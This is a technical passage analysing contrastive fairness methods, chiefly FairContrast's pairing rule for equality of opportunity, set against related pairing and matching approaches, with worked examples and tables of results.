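InfoNCE gives only a lower bound on the mutual information I(Z;Z⁺), which is at least log K minus the loss. The paper gives the gap between the two as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of Z and Z⁺ and the product of their separate distributions. But that divergence is I(Z;Z⁺) by definition, so the bound would always be zero and the loss would be log K for every encoder. The actual gap varies between encoders, so one encoder can have a lower loss than another without having higher mutual information.

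The shortfall can be large. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) calculate that if the true value is 2 bits, the InfoNCE bound is at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. It never reaches the true value with a finite number of candidates. They also found that a corrected loss, which estimates mutual information much better, did not produce more useful representations. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) had already reported that a more flexible similarity function, which can only tighten the bound, may make the representations worse. Mutual information probably does not explain why contrastive learning works.

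For cross-group pairs, the proposition's conclusion that I(Z;Z⁺) equals I(Z;Y) does not follow from its assumption that Z and Z⁺ are independent once the outcome is known. The assumption implies only that I(Z;Z⁺) is at most I(Z;Y). Suppose both outcomes are equally common and Z is a single binary digit that matches the outcome 90% of the time. Then I(Z;Y) is 0.53 bits. Two people with the same outcome have the same digit only 82% of the time, so I(Z;Z⁺) is 0.32 bits.

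The sampler in the proof also draws only favourable anchors, so Y is constant, I(Z;Y) is zero, and only the group term remains. The proof also assumes that Z carries no information about whether a pair is cross-group or same-group. FairContrast's rule always gives a high-earning man a cross-group partner and never gives a high-earning woman one. The assumption therefore holds only if Z already carries no information about the sex of high earners, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove.

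The last problem is that with two groups, "the other group" is a specific group. Suppose that half of the high earners are men, that the encoder records sex and nothing else, and that every anchor, man or woman, gets a partner of the other sex with probability π. Among high earners the true mutual information is

1 + π log₂ π + (1 − π) log₂ (1 − π) bits,

while the proposition gives 1 − π.

| Share of cross-group pairs, π | True I(Z;Z⁺), bits | Value from the proposition, bits |
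|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The anchor's sex reveals the partner's with certainty whether all partners are of the other sex or all are of the same sex. *InfoNCE is variational inference in a recognition parameterised model* (2021) notes that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation. Swapping two labels is such a transformation, so mutual information is the same in both cases, and maximizing it would favour recording sex as much at π = 1 as at π = 0.

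FairContrast's actual rule avoids this problem, because every high earner's partner is a woman and the anchor's sex gives no information about her. But it creates another problem, because high-earning men are never positives, although the InfoNCE version uses them as negatives. An encoder that records sex makes it possible to rule them out as partners, so recording sex would lower the loss if the similarity function were flexible enough. Cosine similarity largely prevents this, because if sex determines where people are in the embedding space, a man cannot be close to the women and far from the other men. Any alignment therefore comes from how the loss measures similarity, so the argument for it has to be geometric.

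### What the distance between partners guarantees

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, so increasing the cosine similarity of partners brings them closer. The remaining question is what this closeness implies about each group as a whole.

The favourable cases of two groups can be paired so that the pairs, taken together, reproduce both groups' distributions of representations. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) defines the Wasserstein distance, W, as the smallest mean distance between partners that any such pairing can achieve. The mean distance in any particular such pairing is therefore at least W.

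Now suppose the head computes a score that changes by at most L for each unit of distance in Z. Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz. The scores of two partners then differ by at most L times their distance, and averaging over the pairs gives

gap in mean scores ≤ L × W ≤ L × mean distance between partners.

The earlier example with three categories (10%, 20% and 70% of the men who would repay, against 10%, 60% and 30% of the women) illustrates the inequality. If the categories are at positions 0, 1 and 2 and the score is the position, the mean scores are 1.6 for the men and 1.2 for the women, a gap of 0.4. The best pairing, which matches as many people as possible within categories, has a mean distance of 0.4, equal to the gap. Random pairs have a mean distance of 0.76.

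Kim and colleagues prove the corresponding result for scores. If matched people's scores differ by δ on average, the groups' mean scores differ by at most δ, however people are matched. Their main theorem concerns demographic parity, but they also show that matching people with the same outcome limits the gap in mean scores among favourable cases. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses the same Lipschitz reasoning to limit the distance between two groups' score distributions.

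This argument supports pairing without any of the assumptions about information, but it has conditions that FairContrast doesn't fully guarantee. One is that the pairs must represent everyone. If every man were paired with the same woman, the pairs could be perfectly close while all the other women were far from the men. Drawing partners at random satisfies this condition on average.

A bigger gap in the argument is that cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, but the head receives Z itself, including its length. Suppose all high-earning men are at (2, 0) and all high-earning women are at (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible, but a head that approves anyone whose first number is above 1.5 approves all of these men and none of these women. FairContrast's description doesn't include a step that gives all representations the same length before they reach the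 head, though adding one would be easy.

Nothing in the training objective limits L, and a head with L = 50 can turn a distance of 0.02 into a score difference of 1.

### Why a hard threshold escapes the bound

Equality of opportunity concerns approvals, which jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so no finite L bounds the change. If every reliable man scores 0.51 and every reliable woman scores 0.49, their mean scores differ by only 0.02, but with a threshold of 0.5 their true positive rates differ by 100 percentage points.

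Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined this weakness in methods that equalize average scores. Adding the same constant to everyone's score leaves the difference between the averages unchanged, but it moves people across the threshold and can greatly change the gap in approval rates. They also trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 records from the Adult data. When they let the models become complex, tightening the constraint on average scores had no effect on the actual gap. Their explanation is that a complex model can satisfy the constraint by changing a few people's scores while leaving most decisions unchanged. They mainly studied demographic parity, but the same problem arises for equality of opportunity when the averages cover only favourable cases.

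A small Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores is a stronger condition than equal averages, and it does limit the approval gap if scores are not too crowded near the threshold. To see why, replace the jump with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width w. Its slope is 1/w, so the groups' averages on the ramp differ by at most W/w, where W is now the Wasserstein distance between their scores. The ramp differs from the jump only for people whose scores lie on it. If one group's scores have a density of at most C, this adds no more than Cw/2. Choosing the best w gives

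gap in true positive rates ≤ √(2 × C × W),

a known inequality that Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, generalize.

The square root makes this a weak guarantee. If one group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is 1, and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 guarantees only that the gap is at most 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points would require a distance of 0.00125 or less. In the example with scores of 0.51 and 0.49, everyone in a group has the same score, so C is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the gap. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) requires a similar condition to estimate gaps in approval rates among favourable cases, because small errors in the score flip decisions near the threshold.

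Developers could train on the decisions more directly by passing the score through a steep S-shaped curve that resembles a jump. But *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) points out that too steep a curve makes the gradients very small and training difficult. The simplest safeguard is to measure the true positive rates at the threshold the lender will use.

### The cost of random partners

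Because FairContrast picks partners at random, the distance between them is a poor measure of how far apart the groups are.

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the mean representations of favourable men and women. Write a man's representation as Z = μ₀ + U and his partner's as Z′ = μ₁ + V, where U and V are their deviations from the means and average zero. Expanding the square gives

E‖Z − Z′‖² = ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖² + E‖U‖² + E‖V‖² − 2E[U·V].

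With a random partner, U and V are independent, so the last term is zero. The two terms before it are the total variances of the groups, which equal the traces (the sums of the diagonal entries) of their covariance matrices Σ₀ and Σ₁. Therefore

E‖Z − Z′‖² = ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖² + tr Σ₀ + tr Σ₁.

The average distance between random partners is zero only if the group means coincide and neither group has any spread, so that all favourable cases share a single point. Reducing this distance aligns the group averages, but it also erases differences among people within each group. A good pairing avoids this by matching people who deviate from their group's mean in the same direction, which makes the term −2E[U·V] negative and lowers the distance without erasing those differences.

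A one-dimensional example shows how badly random pairing can mislead. Sorted pairs match people by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, which gives the smallest possible distance in one dimension.

| Favourable men | Favourable women | Same distribution? | Mean squared distance, random pairs | Mean squared distance, sorted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 1 | Half at 0, half at 1 | Yes | 1/2 | 0 |
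| Half at 0, half at 1 | All at 1/2 | No | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All at 1/2 | All at 1/2 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

In the first row the groups match exactly, so every head has equal true positive rates. Sorted pairs have zero distance, but half of the random pairs consist of a 0 and a 1, so their mean squared distance is 1/2. Moving all the women to 1/2 lowers this to 1/4, but the groups no longer match. A head with a threshold of 3/4 would then approve half of the men and none of the women. Training on random pairs could therefore move the groups from a fair state to an unfair one on the way to the single point in the third row.

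FairContrast also pairs high-earning women with each other, and two random women have a mean squared distance of 2 tr Σ₁. With 85 men and 15 women among 100 high earners, the average over all their pairs is

0.85 × ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖² + 0.85 × tr Σ₀ + 1.15 × tr Σ₁.

The women's spread counts for more than the men's, although there are far fewer women. Women are the wrong group to compress if the head has to distinguish among those near the threshold.

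### What the negatives do

The argument so far omits the push from the negatives. The InfoNCE loss for one anchor is −sim(anchor, partner)/τ plus the logarithm of the sum of exp(sim/τ) over all candidates. The first term is lowest when the anchor and its partner coincide. The second rises when the anchor is similar to all the candidates, so it works against shrinking.

Suppose half of the high earners of each sex are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), and τ = 1. Random partners have an average similarity of 1/2. If all high earners shrank to one point, this would rise to 1, and the first part of the loss would fall by 0.5. But if the negatives are many other high earners, the second part would rise by 0.38. The total loss would then fall by only 0.12, so the negatives cancel about three-quarters of the pull. They cannot cancel all of it in this example, because a random partner is, on average,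 no more similar to the anchor than the other high earners are.

Low earners, when used as negatives, push the high earners away as a group, which doesn't require the high earners to differ from one another. If the supervised version removes other high earners from the denominator, as its description suggests, no term in the contrastive loss counteracts the shrinkage, and the loss is lowest at class collapse.

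The negatives can also keep the two groups apart. Suppose all high-earning men are at one point and all high-earning women at another, with similarity c, and the negatives are again a large number of high earners. Let m be the share of men. Under FairContrast's pairing rule with τ = 1, the average loss, apart from a constant, is

m × [−c + log(m e + (1 − m) eᶜ)] + (1 − m) × [−1 + log(m eᶜ + (1 − m) e)].

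At c = 1, where the groups coincide, the slope of this function is m(1 − 2m). If men are more than half of the high earners, the slope is negative and the loss is lowest when the groups merge. If they are fewer than half, the slope is positive and moving the groups slightly apart lowers the loss, because the push between the sexes with women as anchors outweighs the pull with men as anchors. Including low earners among the negatives makes merging somewhat easier.

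Men make up 85% of the high earners in the Adult data, so on balance the pairing rule favours merging the groups. If the disadvantaged group supplied most of the favourable cases, the same rule could train the encoder to separate the groups.

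## Which samples should be paired, and what does each choice do?

FairContrast pairs each high-earning man with a random high-earning woman, but a contrastive loss can use many other rules. The developer chooses the anchor's partners and its negatives, and either choice can train the encoder to record the protected attribute or to ignore it. The table shows how six rules from other work apply to one anchor, a high-earning woman.

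| Rule | The loss pulls her towards | The loss pushes her away from | Intended criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome together, same group apart | Other high earners | Other women | Demographic parity |
| Comparisons within one group | An altered copy of herself | Other women | No single one |
| Negatives from the same group | Other high earners | Low-earning women | Equalized odds |
| Spreading each group within an outcome | Other high earners and an altered copy of herself | Low earners and other high-earning women | Equalized odds |
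| Minority towards majority | A high-earning man | A negative sample | No single one |
| Generated partner | A generated male version of herself | Other women | Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness |

### Same outcome together, same group apart

Shen and colleagues proposed an early pairing rule in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021). One part of their loss pulls together people with the same outcome, and another pushes apart people with the same protected attribute. If the pushing spreads women out among men, no region of the representation contains only one sex. This pushing applies regardless of outcome. In *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (2022), Chi, Chang and colleagues class the rule among those that aim in principle at demographic parity.

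The two parts of the loss conflict when outcome and group are correlated. Men make up 85% of the high earners in Adult, so the loss pushes a high-earning man away from most of the people it also pulls him towards. In a later comparison by Shen and colleagues, the contrastive loss that mixed the groups regardless of outcome did not narrow the gap in true positive rates on the biographies.

### Comparisons within one group

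Contrastive learning can reward an encoder for recording sex even without outcome labels. Two altered copies of a photograph always show a person of the same sex, while a randomly chosen photograph may show someone of the other sex. In a batch with equal numbers of men and women, an encoder that records only sex can rule out half of the negatives, lowering the loss by up to log 2 (about 0.69).

Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning*, remove this reward by drawing the anchor, its partner and all negatives from a single group. Suppose the similarity of two people is s, plus an extra g if they have the same sex. In a batch of women, every term of the InfoNCE fraction then contains

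exp((s + g)/τ) = exp(s/τ) × exp(g/τ),

and the last factor cancels. Recording sex no longer helps the encoder find the right partner.

But this rule doesn't directly penalize recording sex either. Ma and colleagues prove that their loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between two copies of a person, given the person's group. They conclude that training reduces the effect of the group, but the bound only shows that the loss rewards information the two copies share within a group. An encoder can still keep a feature that helps identify people within each sex and also differs between the sexes, such as hair length.

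In their experiments, they train the encoder without outcomes, freeze it, and then train a small head with outcomes. For tables of personal data, they make the copies by adding random noise to each feature. The comparison below is with SimCLR, the ordinary contrastive method of Chen and colleagues. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities.

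| Task (protected attribute) | Accuracy, SimCLR | Accuracy, one group at a time | TPR gap, SimCLR | TPR gap, one group at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income (sex) | 83.1% | 85.4% | 0.320 | 0.090 |
| COMPAS: reoffending (race) | 71.2% | 71.0% | 0.134 | 0.081 |
| Crime: crime level (race) | 82.1% | 82.6% | 0.383 | 0.183 |
| German Credit: credit approval (age) | 72.5% | 74.3% | 0.195 | 0.062 |
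| Law School: exam result (race) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 0.110 | 0.056 |
| CelebA: attractiveness (sex) | 81.7% | 82.1% | 0.110 | 0.048 |

The gap shrank in every row, and accuracy fell only on COMPAS, by 0.2 points. But the Adult row contains an error. Ma and colleagues define the equalized odds gap as the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, yet for Adult they report a sum of 0.070, which is less than the 0.090 they report for the true positive rate (TPR) gap alone. Without Adult, the average TPR gap on the tabular datasets still falls from 0.206 to 0.096.

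The baseline is also unusually unfair. In a separate test with two image models of the same design, ordinary supervised training gave a TPR gap of 0.080 and contrastive training without labels gave 0.310, at almost the same accuracy. Halving or even quartering the gap may therefore only remove unfairness that the contrastive training introduced. On Adult, LAFTR, an older adversarial method, had a gap of only 0.026, with 84.0% accuracy.

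Adding strong noise to the tables and using a low temperature gave the smallest gaps, but the resulting representations predicted income poorly. Ma and colleagues got the best accuracy with mild noise and a temperature of 0.25.

### Negatives from the same group

In 2022, Park, Lee and colleagues added outcome labels in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*. They start from the supervised loss of Khosla and colleagues, in which everyone with the anchor's outcome is a positive. They keep those positives but use as negatives only people with a different outcome and the same protected attribute as the anchor.

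A small calculation shows the effect. Take 45 high-earning men, 5 high-earning women, 5 low-earning men and 45 low-earning women. Suppose an encoder records only sex, so that two people have a similarity of 1 if they are the same sex and −1 if they are not. Because sex predicts income here, the average similarity between an anchor and its positives is about 0.64. With a temperature of 1, and leaving out a constant that depends only on the number of people, the two losses are roughly

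ordinary supervised loss: −0.64 + log[(e + e⁻¹)/2] = −0.21

same-group negatives: −0.64 + 1 = 0.36.

An encoder that gives everyone the same representation scores 0 on both losses. The ordinary loss therefore rewards using sex as a stand-in for income. The modified loss penalizes it, because every negative then has the maximum possible similarity to the anchor, while some positives have less.

Park and colleagues also correct for group sizes. In the ordinary loss, every person counts equally, so the largest groups dominate. Their "group-wise normalization" gives each combination of outcome and protected attribute the same total weight, both as anchors and as positives. In Adult, this would raise high-earning women's share of the pull on a high-earning man from 15% to 50%.

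They tested the method on CelebA with a standard image network and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the results for predicting whether annotators labelled a face attractive, with sex as the protected attribute. Here the equalized odds gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
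| Cross-entropy only | 79.6% | 27.8 |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 80.5% | 30.5 |
| Supervised contrastive loss with an adversary | 76.6% | 21.0 |
| Same-group negatives | 79.1% | 11.5 |
| Same-group negatives, normalized | 79.1% | 6.5 |

The uncorrected contrastive loss was more accurate than cross-entropy but less fair. Changing the negatives removed almost two-thirds of its gap and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Normalization removed nearly half of the remaining gap without lowering accuracy further. It reduced the gap in all nine combinations of task and protected attribute that Park and colleagues tried, and the normalized method had the smallest gap of all the methods in each. Because the gap is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, a gap of 6.5 points could still mean a 13-point difference in true positive rates if the false positive rates are equal.

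The method also works with fewer labels. One version uses no outcome labels in the contrastive stage, and its only positive is an altered copy of the anchor. It had a gap of 14.8 points and an accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 29.4 points and 75.7% for SimCLR. When sex was known for only half of the images, the better of two ways of handling the rest gave a gap of 12.8 points. When sex was known for 5%, the same approach gave 18.8 points, which was still smaller than the 21.0 points of the adversarial version, which used sex labels for all the images.

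These figures are not comparable with those of Ma and colleagues, although both teams predicted attractiveness on CelebA. Ma and colleagues report an equalized odds gap of 0.212 for SimCLR. Their gap is a sum, and halving it gives an average of 10.6 points, little more than a third of the 29.4 that Park and colleagues measured for the same method. Ma and colleagues used a larger network, and other training details may also have differed. Comparing pairing rules is therefore only informative when one team ran both.

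### Spreading each group within an outcome

Chi and colleagues designed a pairing rule for equalized odds from the start. Their anchors are texts, and an altered copy of a text might be the result of translating it into another language and back. Write Z for the representation of a text and Z′ for that of its copy. They show that

I(Z;A|Y) ≈ I(Z;Z′|Y) − I(Z;Z′|A,Y),

with an error no larger than the uncertainty about Z that remains once Z′ and the outcome are known.

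The first term on the right measures how well a copy identifies its original among all texts with the same outcome. The second measures this among texts that also have the same protected attribute. If the copy is recognizable only by its group, only the first term is large. Suppose men and women are equally common among people with a given outcome. An encoder that records only sex has 1 − 0 = 1 bit of group information. One that records only a yes-or-no detail unrelated to sex, with both answers equally common, has 1 − 1 = 0 bits. One that records both has 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

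Chi and colleagues lower the first term with the ordinary supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together all texts with the same outcome. They raise the second by adding a loss that makes a text similar to its own copy and different from other texts with the same outcome and group. Together, the two losses keep texts with the same outcome close while spreading out each group's members among them, so that the groups mix. FairContrast does the opposite by pulling high-earning women towards each other.

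The losses follow only loosely from the formula. The derivation replaces the first term with an upper bound and assumes that the similarity of two texts is proportional to the probability that one is a copy of the other. If every class shrank to a single point, the added loss would be about log n for n equally similar candidates, or 3.5 for 32 of them, although Chi and colleagues write that both losses would be zero. The added loss therefore resists class collapse, which is an advantage over rules that only pull favourable cases together.

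They tested the method with BERT, a widely used language model, on two datasets. The first has 42,906 online comments, which the classifier labels as toxic or harmless. Its two groups are comments that mention Black identity and comments that don't. The second is the collection of biographies from Shen and colleagues' comparison. In both datasets, giving more weight to the added loss narrowed the equalized odds gap but worsened the predictions.

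The closest competing method was iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the group and then deletes the direction the classifier used. On the biographies, the two methods had similar trade-offs, and the contrastive method varied less between runs. On the comments, null-space projection did better at F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.64, while the contrastive method had the smaller gap at an F1 score of about 0.58. (F1 combines the share of toxic comments found with the share of flagged comments that are toxic.) Adversarial training did worse than both, even though Chi and colleagues had adapted it to equalized odds.

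### Moving the minority towards the majority

*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) moves only one member of each pair, whereas most contrastive losses move both. It starts from a trained model and adds small matrices that adjust the model's weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). A detector inside the model estimates whether an input belongs to the minority group, and the model uses the adjustment only if the detector's score is above a threshold.

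The anchor is a minority sample, and its positive is a majority sample with the same outcome. The loss for one anchor is

max(0, distance to the positive − distance to the negative + margin).

This loss trains only the adjustment, which is normally switched off for the majority, so the minority's representations move while the majority's mostly stay where they are. This makes sense if the model represents the majority better, but it could also discard information that is useful only for the minority.

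Unlike InfoNCE, this loss stops pulling the positive closer once it is nearer than the negative by the margin. With a margin of 1, a positive at distance 0.5 and a negative at distance 2 give a loss of zero. The two groups can then remain 0.5 apart, so this loss is less likely to erase differences within a class, but also less likely to make the groups overlap.

Zhou and colleagues work out when the correction leaves overall accuracy unharmed. Let p be the minority's share of the population, and compare each group's accuracy with the adjustment always on and always off. The condition is

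(share of minority flagged) / (share of majority flagged) ≥ (1 − p)/p × (majority's loss) / (minority's gain).

If the minority is 10% of the population and would gain 10 points while the majority would lose 1, the right side is 0.9, and any detector better than chance meets the condition. If the majority would lose 5 points instead, the detector has to flag minority members at least 4.5 times as often as majority members.

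Two of the three datasets have little to do with discrimination. In one of them, CelebA, the task is to predict a person's sex, and the groups are people with and without blond hair. With group labels for part of the training data, FairNet reduced the equalized odds gap from 10.6 to 5.6 points and raised accuracy from 95.8% to 95.9%. Replacing the contrastive loss with cross-entropy left a gap of 8.5 points, so the pairing accounts for more than half of the improvement. Without the detector, the gap was 5.3 points, but accuracy fell to 94.1%. A version with no group labels, which treated unusual representations as the minority, had a gap of 7.3 points. The version with the smallest gap, 3.8 points, had the group labels even at test time.

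The third dataset, HateXplain, contains social media posts that the model classifies as hate speech or not. Zhou and colleagues corrected first for race and then for gender, with these results for gender:

| | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after | BERT, before | BERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap | 13.0 | 2.0 | 18.2 | 8.8 |
| Equalized odds gap | 11.3 | 7.4 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| Demographic parity gap | 7.4 | 12.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
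| Accuracy | 79.5% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.7% |

With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the true positive rates (TPR) became nearly equal, but the gap in demographic parity grew by 5.5 points. The equalized odds gap is smaller than the TPR gap in both "before" columns, so it must be an average of the gaps in true and false positive rates rather than their sum or maximum. That would mean DistilBERT's gap in false positive rates rose from 9.6 to 12.8 points. Equality of opportunity allows this increase, but it cancels much of the gain in equalized odds.

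FairNet also treats people differently at decision time based on a guess about their group. This raises the same legal doubts as thresholds that depend on estimated race or sex. Pairing samples during training would avoid these doubts.

### Generating the partner

A real partner differs from the anchor in many ways besides sex. *DualFair* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead generates a partner meant to differ only in sex and whatever follows from it. One network compresses a person's data into a short list of numbers and is trained against an adversary to leave out the person's sex. A second network reconstructs the data from this list with the other sex. To keep the result realistic, the program converts the generated data back to the original sex and penalizes any difference from the original data.

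The contrastive loss pulls each person's representation towards that of their generated version. This serves counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person get the same decision as they would have got with a different protected attribute. The loss also aligns the groups as a whole by making the representations in each group follow the same fixed distribution. A separate part of the loss makes the representation of a slightly altered row resemble that of the original, so that it keeps useful information.

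Random pairs can only come close together if the whole class shrinks. Generated partners largely avoid this problem because two high-earning women can stay far apart as long as each is close to her own male version. The generator's weakness is that it learns from correlations in the data, which do not show what would have been different if a woman had been a man. The adversary may also miss some information about sex.

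DualFair needs no outcome labels, so a developer can use it before anyone has chosen a task. Han and colleagues tested it on six datasets and found that it improved both kinds of fairness while preserving accuracy. But a method without outcome labels cannot identify the favourable cases, and aligning whole groups can create the gap in true positive rates that equality of opportunity forbids. In the loan example, 80 people in group 0 and 50 in group 1 would repay. If a lender approves 65 people in each group, choosing repayers first, the true positive rate is 81% in group 0 and 100% in group 1.

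### Matching people and comparing their scores

Fairness Through Matching, by Kim and colleagues, also pairs people across groups, matching each member of one group with a member of the other. It penalizes the average difference between the model's scores for the two partners and leaves the representation alone.

Any one-to-one matching of two equally large groups leads to demographic parity in this way, because Kim and colleagues proved that the groups' mean scores can differ by no more than partners' scores do on average. The converse also holds approximately. If the two groups' scores have nearly the same distribution, matching people by score rank gives pairs with nearly equal scores. Every model that satisfies demographic parity therefore has an implicit matching, which shows which members of the two groups it treats alike.

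A poor matching can produce an absurd model. Kim and colleagues consider a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. One model approves everyone above 1/2 in group 0 and everyone below 1/2 in group 1. It satisfies demographic parity because it approves half of each group, but it treats someone at 0.7 in group 0 like someone at 0.2 in group 1. If the people above 1/2 are exactly those who would repay, the true positive rate is 100% in group 0 and 0% in group 1. Matching people with the same value of the feature produces a model that approves the same half in both groups.

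Random pairs are no better, because the average difference between random partners is zero only if the model gives everyone the same score.

Kim and colleagues therefore look for the matching with the smallest total squared distance between partners' features, a problem known as optimal transport. At each training step on Adult, the program does the following:

1. Draw 1,024 people from each group.
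2. Calculate the squared distance between every possible pair.
3. Find the one-to-one matching with the lowest total.
4. Add the average difference between partners' scores to the usual prediction loss, multiplied by a weight.

Close partners usually belong to the same subgroup, so pairing them should also make the model fairer within subgroups. Kim and colleagues prove a bound to that effect, although it weakens as the subgroup gets smaller. In Dutch census data, the gap between men and women in favourable predictions was 0.204 among married people with matching, against 0.237 to 0.372 for three methods that don't match people. Among unmarried people it was 0.068, slightly worse than the best of the three at 0.061.

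### Adding the outcome to the matching

Matching by features alone can pair a high earner with a low earner, and the constraint then forces their scores closer together. In a second version, Kim and colleagues add a penalty to the distance between two people whose outcomes differ. They argue that a large enough penalty will ensure that partners have the same outcome, so the constraint will also limit the gaps in equalized odds.

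That argument works only if the base rates are equal. With 100 people from each group of the loan example, at most 50 pairs can consist of two repayers and at most 20 of two defaulters. So at least 30 pairs must match a repayer from group 0 with a defaulter from group 1, whatever the penalty, and the constraint pushes the two scores in each of these pairs together.

Including the outcome nevertheless helped a little on Adult, where Kim and colleagues compared the two versions at two fixed gaps in approval rates:

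| Approval gap | Matching based on | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | Features | 0.806 | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| 0.033 | Features and outcome | 0.810 | 0.043 | 0.013 |
| 0.054 | Features | 0.826 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| 0.054 | Features and outcome | 0.830 | 0.021 | 0.019 |

At both levels, accuracy rose by 0.4 points and the TPR gap fell by about one point. These are averages over five random splits of the data, without error margins. Each test set contains only about 550 high-earning women, so one point corresponds to five or six of them.

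The choice of criterion made a bigger difference than the matching. Reducing the approval gap from 0.054 to 0.033 increased the TPR gap by about two points in both versions, so demographic parity is a poor substitute for equality of opportunity. Kim and colleagues say that their method would extend to equality of opportunity by matching only favourable cases, but they leave this to future work. This matching would also remove the problem with unequal base rates, because every partner would have the same outcome.

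### Constraining scores or representations

Kim and colleagues also compared their method, using matching by features alone, with three that first learn a fair representation and then train a predictor on it. On the Adult dataset, when the gap in mean scores was about 0.06, matching had an accuracy of 0.835, and the others had 0.823, 0.820 and 0.815. On three other datasets, matching was between 0 and 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the best of the others.

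The method that scored 0.815 is the most informative comparison because it also uses optimal transport between the groups' features. It moves people's data towards their matches and then trains the predictor on the altered data, which loses detail the predictor could have used. Fairness Through Matching changes only the training penalty. But none of the three competitors uses a contrastive loss, and the comparison concerns demographic parity, so it is only indirect evidence against aligning the favourable cases.

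Constraining the scores also has drawbacks. It corrects only one predictor, whereas a lender can build many predictors on one representation. The model in these experiments also takes the protected attribute as an input. On Adult, changing only a person's recorded sex left the decision the same in 93.5% of cases. This was better than the three methods without matching, which ranged from 89.9% to 91.5%, but it means about one decision in fifteen depended directly on sex.

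Matching similar people could also improve contrastive pairing. FairContrast could pair each high-earning man with a high-earning woman whose work and education resemble his, instead of a random one. Optimal transport can make these matches while giving every woman an equal share of the men. If each man were matched with the most similar woman, a few women might be paired with most of the men and others with none.

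## Do the published results show that equality of opportunity was reached?

The published results do not show that equality of opportunity was reached. Tayebi and colleagues justify their pairing rule by equality of opportunity, but they report only demographic parity gaps (gaps in approval rates), not true positive rates. These gaps are small, but on the Adult data equal true positive rates are not the most likely explanation.

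### The experiments

Tayebi and colleagues tested FairContrast on Adult, German Credit and Heritage Health. Heritage Health covers about 50,000 patients, and the task is to predict an index of ten-year mortality risk.

The FairContrast paper compares its method with a plain network and six other methods. FCRL, CVIB and adversarial forgetting learn representations that contain little information about the group. VIME and SCARF learn representations of tables but aren't designed for fairness. The sixth method adds copies of people with the protected attribute flipped and trains on them with the same supervised contrastive loss as FairContrast. According to the paper, each accuracy is the mean of five runs with different random seeds, and each gap is the largest of the five.

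| Method | Adult: accuracy, parity gap | German Credit: accuracy, parity gap | Heritage Health: accuracy, parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.5%, 0.1855 | 78.5%, 0.3125 | 84.6%, 0.6468 |
| FCRL | 83.3%, 0.1600 | 72.4%, 0.1035 | 78.3%, 0.4407 |
| CVIB | 81.3%, 0.1350 | 69.5%, 0.0244 | 78.9%, 0.4982 |
| Adversarial forgetting | 84.1%, 0.1635 | 68.0%, 0.0963 | 81.7%, 0.5733 |
| Flipped attribute | 84.5%, 0.1639 | 78.0%, 0.0660 | Not tested (nine groups) |
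| VIME, semi-supervised | 84.3%, 0.1500 | 76.5%, 0.0431 | 82.2%, 0.5463 |
| VIME, self-supervised | 84.5%, 0.1779 | 78.0%, 0.0482 | 84.2%, 0.6192 |
| SCARF | 82.1%, 0.1848 | 73.0%, 0.1862 | 77.1%, 0.6444 |
| FairContrast, InfoNCE | 84.4%, 0.1201 | 78.0%, 0.0297 | 84.2%, 0.4410 |
| FairContrast, supervised | 84.4%, 0.0255 | 78.0%, 0.0099 | 84.3%, 0.4135 |

The supervised version had the smallest gap on every dataset. Compared with the plain network, it reduced the gap by 86% on Adult, 97% on German Credit and 36% on Heritage Health, and it lost at most half a point of accuracy.

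The comparison with flipped attributes is the most informative, because the two methods use the same loss but different partners. On the Adult dataset, the gap was 0.1639 with flipped copies and 0.0255 with real partners chosen by the pairing rule. The choice of partners therefore probably matters a great deal, although the rule may also bring more women into each batch, which could explain part of the effect.

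The Heritage Health result is hard to interpret. Tayebi and colleagues define the parity gap for two groups and don't explain how they calculated it for nine. Illness also becomes more common with age, so an accurate model should predict high risk more often for older patients.

The paper also gives no measurements to support its claim that more cross-group pairs narrow the gap in equality of opportunity.

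### What the parity gap says about true positive rates

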